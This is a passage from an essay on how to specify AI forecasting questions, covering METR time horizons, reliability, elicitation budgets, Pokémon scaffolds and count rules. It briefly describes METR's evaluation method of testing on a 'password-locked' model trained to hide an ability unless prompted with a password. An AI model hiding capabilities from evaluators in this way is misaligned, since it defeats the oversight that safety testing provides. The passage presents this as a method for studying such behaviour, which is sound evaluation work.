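The wording also leaves open whether the 1% applies to loads or to dishes. With 40 dishes in a load, an error rate of 1% per dish means a third of loads include an error. An error rate of 1% per load means roughly one error in 4,000 dishes.

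### How METR measures a time horizon

Unlike the examples so far, METR fixes the success rate rather than the task. It estimates how long a task can be before a model falls below that rate.

METR begins by timing people on its tasks. In early 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew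 the code might be much faster.

A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one, where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When a task's length t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

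METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first figure is 5.5 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.8. The curve is shallow, so a task has to be 5.5 times shorter for GPT-5's failure rate to fall from 50% to 20%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of requiring a higher success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of the original trend at four months. If that rate and the shape of the curve stay the same, the table shows how long forecasters would have to wait for a later model to do two-hour tasks at each success rate.

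| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Extra wait for the same length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | none |
| 80% | 25 min | about 10 months |
| 95% (extrapolated) | about 4 min | about 21 months |
| 99% (extrapolated) | about 30 seconds | about 33 months |

Changing "50%" to "80%" in a question therefore delays a yes by most of a year. The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Models also occasionally fail trivial tasks, which the curve hardly allows for, so there may be no length at which a given model reaches 99%. METR mentions research suggesting that people also fail at trivial tasks, once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

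These odd failures also affect the 50% figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR changed all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve became much steeper without the early failures, which lowered the 50% point and nearly doubled the 80% point to over two hours. If a question is based on the 50% horizon, the figure it uses can therefore fall when a model becomes more reliable at easy work.

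### How far to trust the latest figures

Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, even though no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the model's high scores on RE-Bench. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

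METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

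The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that would shift the date when a model passes a given threshold by about five months. The answer to a question such as "Will METR report a 50% horizon of 100 hours by June?" could easily depend on who timed the tasks.

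Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in this flat stretch, where a small change in ability or in the fitting method changes the estimate a lot.

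Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not measure reliable performance. He is right that the headline figure does not show how long a task people can safely delegate. But researchers need far fewer tasks to find the point where a model fails half the time than the point where it fails once in a hundred.

### Whether reliability lags behind capability

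The strongest evidence that reliability lagged behind capability in 2026 comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and four other computer scientists. They tested whether AI agents behave the same way when repeating a task, cope with imperfect conditions, know when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid disastrous mistakes. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability improved half as fast as average accuracy on a general benchmark for agents and one-seventh as fast on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent model, at 73%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 25% on avoiding potentially catastrophic mistakes.

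METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which suggests that reliability is behind but not falling further behind. It also found that a curve with one common slope for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each model. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. These data therefore show little sign that newer models have become more or less reliable relative to their ability, though the slopes may be too noisy to reveal a change.

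The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. METR measures how often a model passes, and its tasks rarely penalise mistakes, a limitation that its researchers acknowledge and Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues also measure how bad the failures are and whether the model gives any warning of them. Their work is the better guide for a task like party planning, where forgetting an allergy is much worse than choosing a dull menu. However, the newest models they tested date from late 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

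More recent results from real work suggest that the gap is still large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on jobs from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work to calculate that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long.

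Part of that difference comes from how people measure time. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's testers did. If so, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which is still enough to change the answer to many questions. An author who writes "an eight-hour task" should say whether that means eight hours for a newcomer or for an experienced employee.

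Systems also fail more often at long tasks because errors accumulate. Kahn describes a study by Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast of three medical AI tools used in sequence, with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. Together they were right only 74% of the time, which is the product of the three figures. Similarly, if a system planning a party for 20 guests handles each guest's reply and dietary needs correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right at only 82% of parties, unless it or somebody else notices the mistakes.

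### What OpenAI's average hides

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave success rates for tasks that the company's researchers had handed to AI agents. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Because somebody needed these tasks done, they are closer to practical task questions than most benchmarks are.

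Success rates varied greatly by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A forecaster who knew only the 46% figure would greatly underestimate how often agents succeed at monitoring and greatly overestimate how often they succeed at writing serving code.

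The overall success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the AI gets no better at any of them. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up 39% of the tasks, the overall rate is 46%. If its share grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%. OpenAI warned that part of its reported improvement could come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

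The success rate could also understate progress if researchers give agents harder problems of the same length as the agents improve. A forecasting question can avoid both biases by fixing the mix of tasks in advance or by requiring a minimum success rate on each kind of work. On two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI's agents meet a requirement of "at least 40% overall" but fail one of "at least 40% on every kind" because of the serving code.

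Like GPT-5's average, the 46% may cover some tasks on which the agents always succeed. A researcher who knew which ones could delegate them without worrying and do the others herself.

### Choosing the rate from the cost of failure

The right success rate to require depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a person lets the AI try a task once, checks the result, and redoes the work by hand if it is wrong. If the task takes H hours by hand, checking takes C hours and catches every failure, and the AI succeeds with probability p, the person spends C + (1 − p)H hours on average. Leaving aside the price of running the AI, this is better than doing the task by hand whenever p is greater than C/H. For a three-hour task that takes 15 minutes to check, a success rate above about 8% saves time. If checking takes two hours, the success rate must be above about 67%.

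By this standard, a system that succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task is worth using if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes. At 25%, checking must take less than 45 minutes, and code is often slow to check. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

If nobody checks the AI's work, the calculation must include L, the total cost of a failure that goes unnoticed. Using the AI then makes sense only if (1 − p)L is less than H, so p must be greater than 1 − H/L. If a brief would take $3,000 of a lawyer's time and an invented case would cost the client $300,000, the AI has to avoid inventing cases in more than 99% of briefs. But a lawyer can look up every cited case fairly cheaply, and with that check a much lower rate is acceptable. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues similarly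 argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as a system that works alone.

A question about whether AI can assist people should therefore allow a low success rate and specify how people will check the work, while a question about whether AI can replace them should require a high rate with no human check. A single rate is often not enough for the second kind, because some failures are much worse than others. For the birthday party, an author could require an acceptable plan in 80% of attempts and set a separate limit of one missed allergy per 1,000 guests. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets that limit takes about 3,000 guests without a missed allergy, or 150 parties of 20. Instead of holding real parties, the author could write 150 guest lists and have the system plan a menu for each.

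## How much help and money the system may have

A model's success rate depends on its set-up. The same model might plan a good party if it can read the parents' email and order food online, but fail if it can only answer in a chat window. A question about the party therefore needs limits on elicitation and on the money the system may use.

### How much the set-up matters

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. Such scaffolds usually cost more in computing and include knowledge of the benchmark. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. The best score for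 2025 was 80.9%, much closer to the second forecast. A forecaster who predicted model progress perfectly could still have been wrong by about 30 percentage points by assuming the wrong level of elicitation.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the other two, the model planned first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by 6 points. The results went against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Some of the gaps between scaffolds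 may come from the tools, since the ReAct version had a web browser and the others had web search.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no difference on software tasks between METR's general scaffolds and the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of resamples, which is a tie, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) barely changed the estimate. People normally check on these products while they work, so testing them without people may have put them at a disadvantage. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

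The results probably differ because a software task needs little more than a command line, which every scaffold provides, while GAIA depends on how well the model can use the web. Party planning needs email, a calendar and a way to pay, so it probably depends on the scaffold even more.

Extra training can matter more than any of this. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. The raw model succeeded at 5% of them, and OpenAI's later training, which taught it to follow instructions and use tools, raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, but a gain that small could be due to chance. Models sold today have already had training like OpenAI's, so their performance already includes the larger gain.

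### From an ordinary user to a skilled team

At the low end, an ordinary user opens a released product, describes the job and leaves the settings alone. Success at this level shows what AI can do for people now, which is useful to parents, employers and economists who study wages. Failure is weaker evidence about the underlying model, because the product may just lack access to the right website.

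With modest effort, a researcher puts the model in a general scaffold, supplies standard tools and fixes obvious faults. This is the best level for measuring progress, because the researcher can keep the scaffold the same while the models change. The scaffold can still favor some models, though. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, a scaffold that proposes and compares several actions before each step.

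At the high end, a skilled team writes special tools, trains the model further and spends heavily on computing. The result shows what somebody determined enough could achieve, so it matters to safety evaluators and to companies deciding whether to develop a product. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking should care about this level even if ordinary users couldn't get the model to hack anything.

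Forecasters who give different dates may only be assuming different levels of help and money. For example, one may expect a team to get an AI system to organize a party in 2026, and another may consistently with that expect parents to be able to do so in 2028.

### A clause for minimal elicitation

Under a minimal elicitation assumption, a task counts as done only if a released product can do it for a person without technical skills, who gives it the instructions a human contractor would need and no other help. For the birthday party, a clause might read:

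> The task counts as done if, by 31 December 2027, an AI product on sale to the public completes it under these conditions. One adult sets the product up in at most two hours, without writing code. They give it the information and account access that a hired party planner would receive, and afterwards only answer questions that such a planner would need to ask. Nobody trains or alters the product for the test. Each party gets one attempt, with no restart except after a power or network failure. Charges for the AI, including that month's subscription, total at most $300. Food, decorations and other purchases come out of the party's own budget.

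The comparison with a hired planner settles many small disputes about how much help is allowed. A planner may ask which weekend suits the family, so the product may ask too. A planner would not expect the parent to catch a wrong address on the invitation, so the attempt fails if the parent corrects it. The $300 is an invented figure, equal to ten hours of a planner's time at $30 an hour.

The clause allows a product with a built-in party planner, since a parent does not care how general the software is. An author who wants evidence of general ability should exclude such features. The rule on training is harder to enforce. It prevents a tester from preparing the model, but the developer may already have trained it on thousands of imaginary parties, and outsiders usually cannot find out. Even professional evaluators depend on what companies tell them. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max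 partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and training.

### How much money real questions allow

Marcus and Brundage suggest a very generous limit for their bet, which is meant to test whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost: about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra allowed roughly the cost of hiring a human for the same job, in cases where the budget made a difference. In an evaluation protocol, METR recommends allowing at least twice the cost of the human labour, to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

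With invented prices for the human work, the three rules give these budgets for computing:

| Task | Human price | Cotra | METR (minimum) | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday party | $300 | $300 | $600 | $1 million |
| Legal brief | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $1 million |
| Book | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |

A fixed sum is far more generous for small jobs than for large ones. Marcus and Brundage allow over 300 times the human price for the brief but less than seven times the human price for the book. Their rule is suitable for testing whether AI can do a task at all, and Cotra's for testing whether it can compete with people.

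The bet also does not define "per task". The $1 million could be for the whole entry on converting proofs, which would give the AI $50,000 for each of the 20 papers, or it could be for each paper, which would allow many more attempts. The limit on labour could matter for scientific discoveries. By Marcus's account, an exceptional mathematician guided the Riemann proof for several months, which would be more than ten person-weeks if he worked on it full time.

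Cotra doubted that exact budgets would matter much, because she thought an AI usually either cannot do a task for any realistic sum or can do it far more cheaply than a person. Her own party task may be an exception. In August 2026 she suggested in Planned Obsolescence that AI might be able to plan a party, but only with more set-up and higher computing costs than anyone would want for a child's birthday. If so, the answer would be no under her budget rule but yes with an allowance of $1 million.

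A larger budget also allows more attempts. If each attempt at a brief costs $300, a $3,000 budget pays for ten, so even a system that fails four times in five will probably write at least one good brief. The extra attempts help only if the system can tell which brief is good. A question author who wants to know how well a system does in a single attempt has to specify that limit, because a budget alone doesn't prevent the system from making several.

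### METR's guidance on elicitation

In its March guidelines, METR (2024) describes how an evaluator can estimate what a model could do with moderate extra effort, without making all of that effort. The evaluator first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold. The evaluator then improves the set-up on a development set of tasks and measures the result on a separate test set, so that the measured gains don't come from tricks that work only on particular tasks.

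The evaluator sorts the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if it is easy to fix for one task but the fix might cause trouble on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

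In the party example, the method would classify a failure as spurious if the system writes the invitation and then waits for approval that nobody has been told to give. If it forgets an allergy that a parent mentioned 50 messages earlier, the failure is real. If its browser cannot handle one bakery's order form, the failure is a tradeoff, because a programmer could fix the problem with that form but could not prepare for every odd website in advance.

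On the test set, evaluators must correct every spurious failure, either by rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They leave real failures alone, provided they made an honest attempt to fix such problems on the development set. They may correct tradeoffs or leave them alone, but they must decide which before the final test. If problems keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important kinds.

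Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to do much better. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try. It also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

METR described these rules as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* adds that the rules take a lot of work to apply and can err in both directions, since an evaluator may wrongly classify a failure as spurious or miss one that was easy to fix. The rules also serve a different purpose from most task questions. Counting a run as a success despite a trivial fault makes sense when the worry is what a determined criminal could do, but not when a parent needs invitations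 sent and the guests never receive them.

### What the Pokémon runs had to work with

Pokémon games are the best-documented example of how much a scaffold can matter. A player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and wins battles over many hours, and several developers have streamed AI models doing this. The best-known full playthroughs had quite different help:

| Model and game | Help from the scaffold | Time to finish |
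|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Game data as text, helpers for mazes and puzzles, changes during the run | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | The finished version of the same scaffold | 406.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Markings on walkable tiles, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | No comparable figure |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots only, in an unpublished scaffold | About 50 hours |

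Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the scaffold for Gemini. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model had trouble reading the screen, so the scaffold took information from the game's memory and turned it into text. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and the model played about as well without them. Two helpers, copies of Gemini with special prompts, found routes through mazes and solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders.

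The second run took half as long as the first. The finished scaffold may explain this, but so may luck or the newer version of the model that Zhang used. In a separate test, reported in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to play the same early part of Pokémon Emerald with the same scaffold. Since one model's times can differ by a factor of three, a factor of two between single runs is weak evidence that the finished scaffold helped.

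Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, a year after Gemini's first win. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post about the stream that Anthropic's David Hershey runs, attributes Gemini's early win to its stronger scaffold. Gemini later finished with weaker scaffolds, including one comparable to Claude's about two months before Claude's win. With similar scaffolds, the gap was therefore closer to two months than a year, though Gemini could still write its own programs to find routes.

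Hershey also changed Claude's scaffold. For Opus 4.7 he added the zoom and the saved screenshots and let the model press more buttons in one step, which makes its step count hard to compare with earlier ones. He had removed other help at various times, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's decisions. Nobody has tested the older models with the new scaffold, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the model. Cotra gives about 112,000 steps for Opus 4.7's whole run, but in the post that is the number of steps the older Opus 4.5 spent in a single building.

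These changes affect Cotra's Pokémon question. She banned special fine-tuning (extra training for the game) and any scaffold that gave more guidance than the one on Hershey's stream. That scaffold changed after she wrote the rule in January 2026, so the limit on guidance changed too. Linking to a dated copy of the scaffold's code would be safer.

By June, Claude Fable 5 needed much less help. Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a run with raw screenshots and no maps, navigation aids or other game data. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu points out that Anthropic did not publish the scaffold, the cost, the number of steps or the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because one success in one attempt would be far more impressive than one in 50.

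*Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) describes a run of 2,000 decisions that took just over seven hours and cost $93.87, or about $13 an hour. At that rate, 50 hours would cost roughly $650, close to what a person on a low wage would earn in the same time. Hu also found that the model remembered written walkthroughs of the games, which makes the lack of a map in the scaffold less of a handicap.

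Cotra thinks the fairest way to compare Claude with a child is by the computing each needs to reach the same level. She puts a child's brain at about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model at about 4 × 10^11 per token. On those figures, a child who plays for 50 hours uses as much computing as a model does for 450 million tokens. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and the comparison leaves out the model's training, which included the walkthroughs.

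Cleaner comparisons use the same scaffold for every model and cover less of the game. Karten and colleagues measured the time to beat the first gym leader, an early opponent, in Pokémon Emerald. Without a scaffold, the models made essentially no progress. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex lost track of where they were in the game, while the same kinds of model succeeded with a scaffold built for Pokémon. With that scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. The game kept running while the models were thinking, so the times partly reflect how fast each model responds.

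The same project shows why a ban on fine-tuning matters. The winning team in its competition had a language model write scripts for parts of the game, then trained small neural networks to imitate and improve on them. Their system finished in 40 minutes, while the best entry that relied on a language model in a scaffold took 1 hour 29 minutes.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compared how much game time newer models needed to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames (roughly 45 minutes at the Game Boy's speed of about 60 frames a second), GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 (roughly 79 minutes) and Grok 4.6 477,140 (roughly 133 minutes). The human record is about 40,435 frames, or roughly 11 minutes. If a question had asked only whether a model "can reach the first badge", the answer would have been the same for all three.

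### Tasks that nobody has tried

A question about Pulitzer-calibre biographies might resolve as no only because no publisher wanted to pay for the experiment. Marcus and Brundage included a feasibility clause to avoid this kind of result, and mentioned tasks without commercial potential as an example. Their judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide.

The clause makes the question fail the clairvoyant test in a new way. Someone who knew everything that happens by the end of 2027 could not look up the result of an attempt that never took place. The judges have to estimate it, and people with the same evidence can reach different estimates. When Cotra asked two AI models about the party, Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably had not.

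Evidence about parts of the task is less useful than it seems. An AI system may be able to write invitations, track replies and order food, but still lose track of the guest list when it has to do all three over four weeks. The hard part may be keeping the work consistent, which a test of a single part would not measure.

The obvious remedy is to hold the test after the deadline with a model that existed before it. An author could give the judges 90 days to arrange this, provided the developer still offers the model. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, using the full computing allowance on one task would cost 50 times the larger of the two stakes, so nobody is likely to pay for it. A cheaper trial can show that a task is feasible, but not that it is infeasible. If a system writes a good brief for $500, the task is certainly feasible for $1 million, but a system that fails at $500 might succeed with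 more money.

Question writers can reduce the guesswork by setting the allowance low enough that someone could realistically pay for a test. They can also state which side has the burden of proof. For example, an untried task might count as done only if every judge thinks that an attempt within the allowance would succeed at least 90% of the time. This makes a yes harder to obtain, but forecasters know how the judges will treat a doubtful case.

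### The argument from missing products

Some people think judges can infer that AI probably can't do a profitable task if nobody is using AI for it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that AI could not yet organise a wedding for 100 guests, because there was already a commercial incentive to do it and she would have heard about the first wedding organised by AI.

This evidence is stronger the more likely people would be to see the ability in use if it existed. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AI can organise the wedding, and an 80% chance that she would have heard of a case if it could. After hearing of none, she should lower her 50% to about 17%. If the chance of hearing of a case had been 30%, she should lower it only to about 41%.

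For weddings, the lower figure may be more realistic than Cotra assumes. A couple have a strong reason not to be the first to use an AI wedding planner, even a good one, because they cannot repeat the day if something goes wrong. New products also take time to build, so an ability that is three months old may not have reached the market, and some users keep quiet about the products they use.

Companies may also not have found out everything their models can do. *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models likely have abilities that better scaffolds would reveal. One commenter doubted that this was true of coding, and thought better scaffolding would raise SWE-bench scores by no more than the gap between two generations of Claude. METR's later comparison of coding scaffolds supports the commenter on coding. Pokémon better supports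 the post's view, since one independent developer got Gemini through the whole game in 2025 while Claude, using a simpler scaffold, was stuck.

The missing-product argument is therefore strongest where many companies have tried hard and a failed trial has minor consequences, as in coding. It also depends on whether a product is worth selling, which is a stricter test than some questions use. If AI needed $100,000 of computing to write a sound legal brief, no law firm would buy the brief, but the task would count as done under Marcus and Brundage's allowance.

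## How many of the tasks must be done

After fixing the tasks, success rate and budget, the author has to say how many of the tasks AI must do. Two well-known Metaculus questions about general AI each require all four of their tests. Marcus and Brundage require eight of ten tasks, while two of seven were enough to decide Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet. Some definitions of AGI require "most" of the tasks people do, without giving a number.

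### The arithmetic of count rules

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has the same chance p of doing each of n tasks by the deadline. Here p is her confidence that AI will meet a task's whole standard, including its success rate. If she gives legal briefs 80%, she is not predicting that AI will write a good brief in 80% of attempts. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI does at least k of them is

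P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n. For an "all" rule this reduces to p^n, so four tasks at 80% each give 0.8^4, or 41%. For eight of ten at 80%, the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes are 30.2%, 26.8% and 10.7%, which add up to 68%. For two of seven at 30%, it is quicker to subtract the failures. The chance of no successes is 8.2% and the chance of exactly one is 24.7%, which leaves 67%.

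| Count rule | 30% per task | 50% per task | 80% per task | 90% per task | Chance per task that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.8% | 6% | 41% | 66% | 84% |
| Three of four | 8% | 31% | 82% | 95% | 61% |
| Eight of ten | 0.2% | 5% | 68% | 93% | 74% |
| Three of five | 16% | 50% | 94% | 99% | 50% |
| Two of seven | 67% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 23% |

Two forecasters can therefore both give a yes about a 67% chance, even though one thinks each task is likely to be done and the other thinks each is unlikely. Small changes to the rule also matter. If each of four tasks has an 80% chance of being done, allowing one failure doubles the chance of a yes from 41% to 82%.

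### When the tasks share a cause

Tasks in a bundle are rarely independent. A better model may improve at legal briefs, film summaries and code all at once, and a slowdown in research would delay all three. If four tasks at 80% each always succeed or fail together, the chance that AI does all four is 80%, because they behave like a single task. Under a lenient rule, the same dependence lowers the chance. With seven tasks at 30% each, the chance that AI does at least two is 67% if the tasks are independent, but 30% if they always succeed or fail together.

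Most real bundles are somewhere in between. Suppose fast progress has a 70% chance and would give each task a 95% chance of being done, while slow progress has a 30% chance and would give each task 45%. Each task still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all four are done is now 58%. For the lenient rule, suppose fast progress has a 40% chance and would give each task a 60% chance, while slow progress would give each task 10%. Each task then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least two of seven are done is 48%.

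A forecaster can avoid assuming that the tasks are independent by taking them in order and estimating how likely AI is to do each one if it has done the ones before it. She might give the legal brief 80%, the film summary 90% if AI can write the brief, and the last two tasks 95% each if it can do the earlier ones. Multiplying these gives a 65% chance that all four are done. If she cannot make such estimates but gives each task an 80% chance on its own, she still knows that the chance of all four being done is between 20% and 80%. It is 20% if no two tasks can fail together.

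### Waiting for the slowest task

Under an "all" rule, a question resolves when AI completes the last task. If AI first plans a party in 2026, writes a sound brief in 2027, makes a short film in 2028 and cooks in an unfamiliar kitchen in 2035, the question resolves in 2035. Under a three-out-of-four rule, it would resolve in 2028. The easy tasks hardly affect the probability under an "all" rule. If three tasks have a 95% chance each and the fourth has 20%, the chance of all four is 17% if they are independent, and can't exceed 20% even if they aren't.

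Sometimes the last task remaining is one that nobody has tested. Suppose AI can certainly do all four tasks, but each has only an independent 70% chance of being publicly tested before the deadline. Without a feasibility clause, the chance of a yes is 0.7^4, or 24%. Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" may have reached the point where only an untested task remains.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

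The question opened in January 2020. In its older wording, which had the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it asked for one system that could pass four tests:

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize |
| Pronouns | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to |
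| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages |
| Video game | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |

In a Turing test, judges talk with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind for chatbots, and nobody ever won its silver prize. The question describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the mathematics test, since about three-quarters of the students who take the exam score below the 75th percentile.

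The system also has to be unified. For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. Metaculus included this condition to rule out specialised programs joined together for the tests. The condition is stricter than the similar one in the Marcus–Brundage bet, which might allow two or three systems.

People disagree about which test is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the system fail. Commercial chatbots are also at a disadvantage because a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a stiff refusal will reveal the machine however intelligent it is. For a chatbot to pass, somebody would probably have to build or instruct a version that imitates a person, which developers have little reason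 to do.

By early 2026 attention had moved to the Atari game. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted on 14 February that AI had already met the other three tests. If he was right and one system could pass all three, a rule requiring only three of the four tests would have resolved the question by then. But Mollick's list credited the Winograd result to GPT-3 and the SAT result to GPT-4, and the question requires one system to pass all four.

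A current model would very probably repeat both results. The requirement that its training data include fewer than ten SAT exams is harder to meet. Developers train leading models on huge amounts of web text, where old exams are common, and seldom publish the full contents of the training data. A strict judge could therefore reject every leading model on the mathematics test, which most people regard as long settled. Blockchain News describes GPT-4's result as about 75% accuracy, which is different from the 75th percentile.

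### The dispute over *Montezuma's Revenge*

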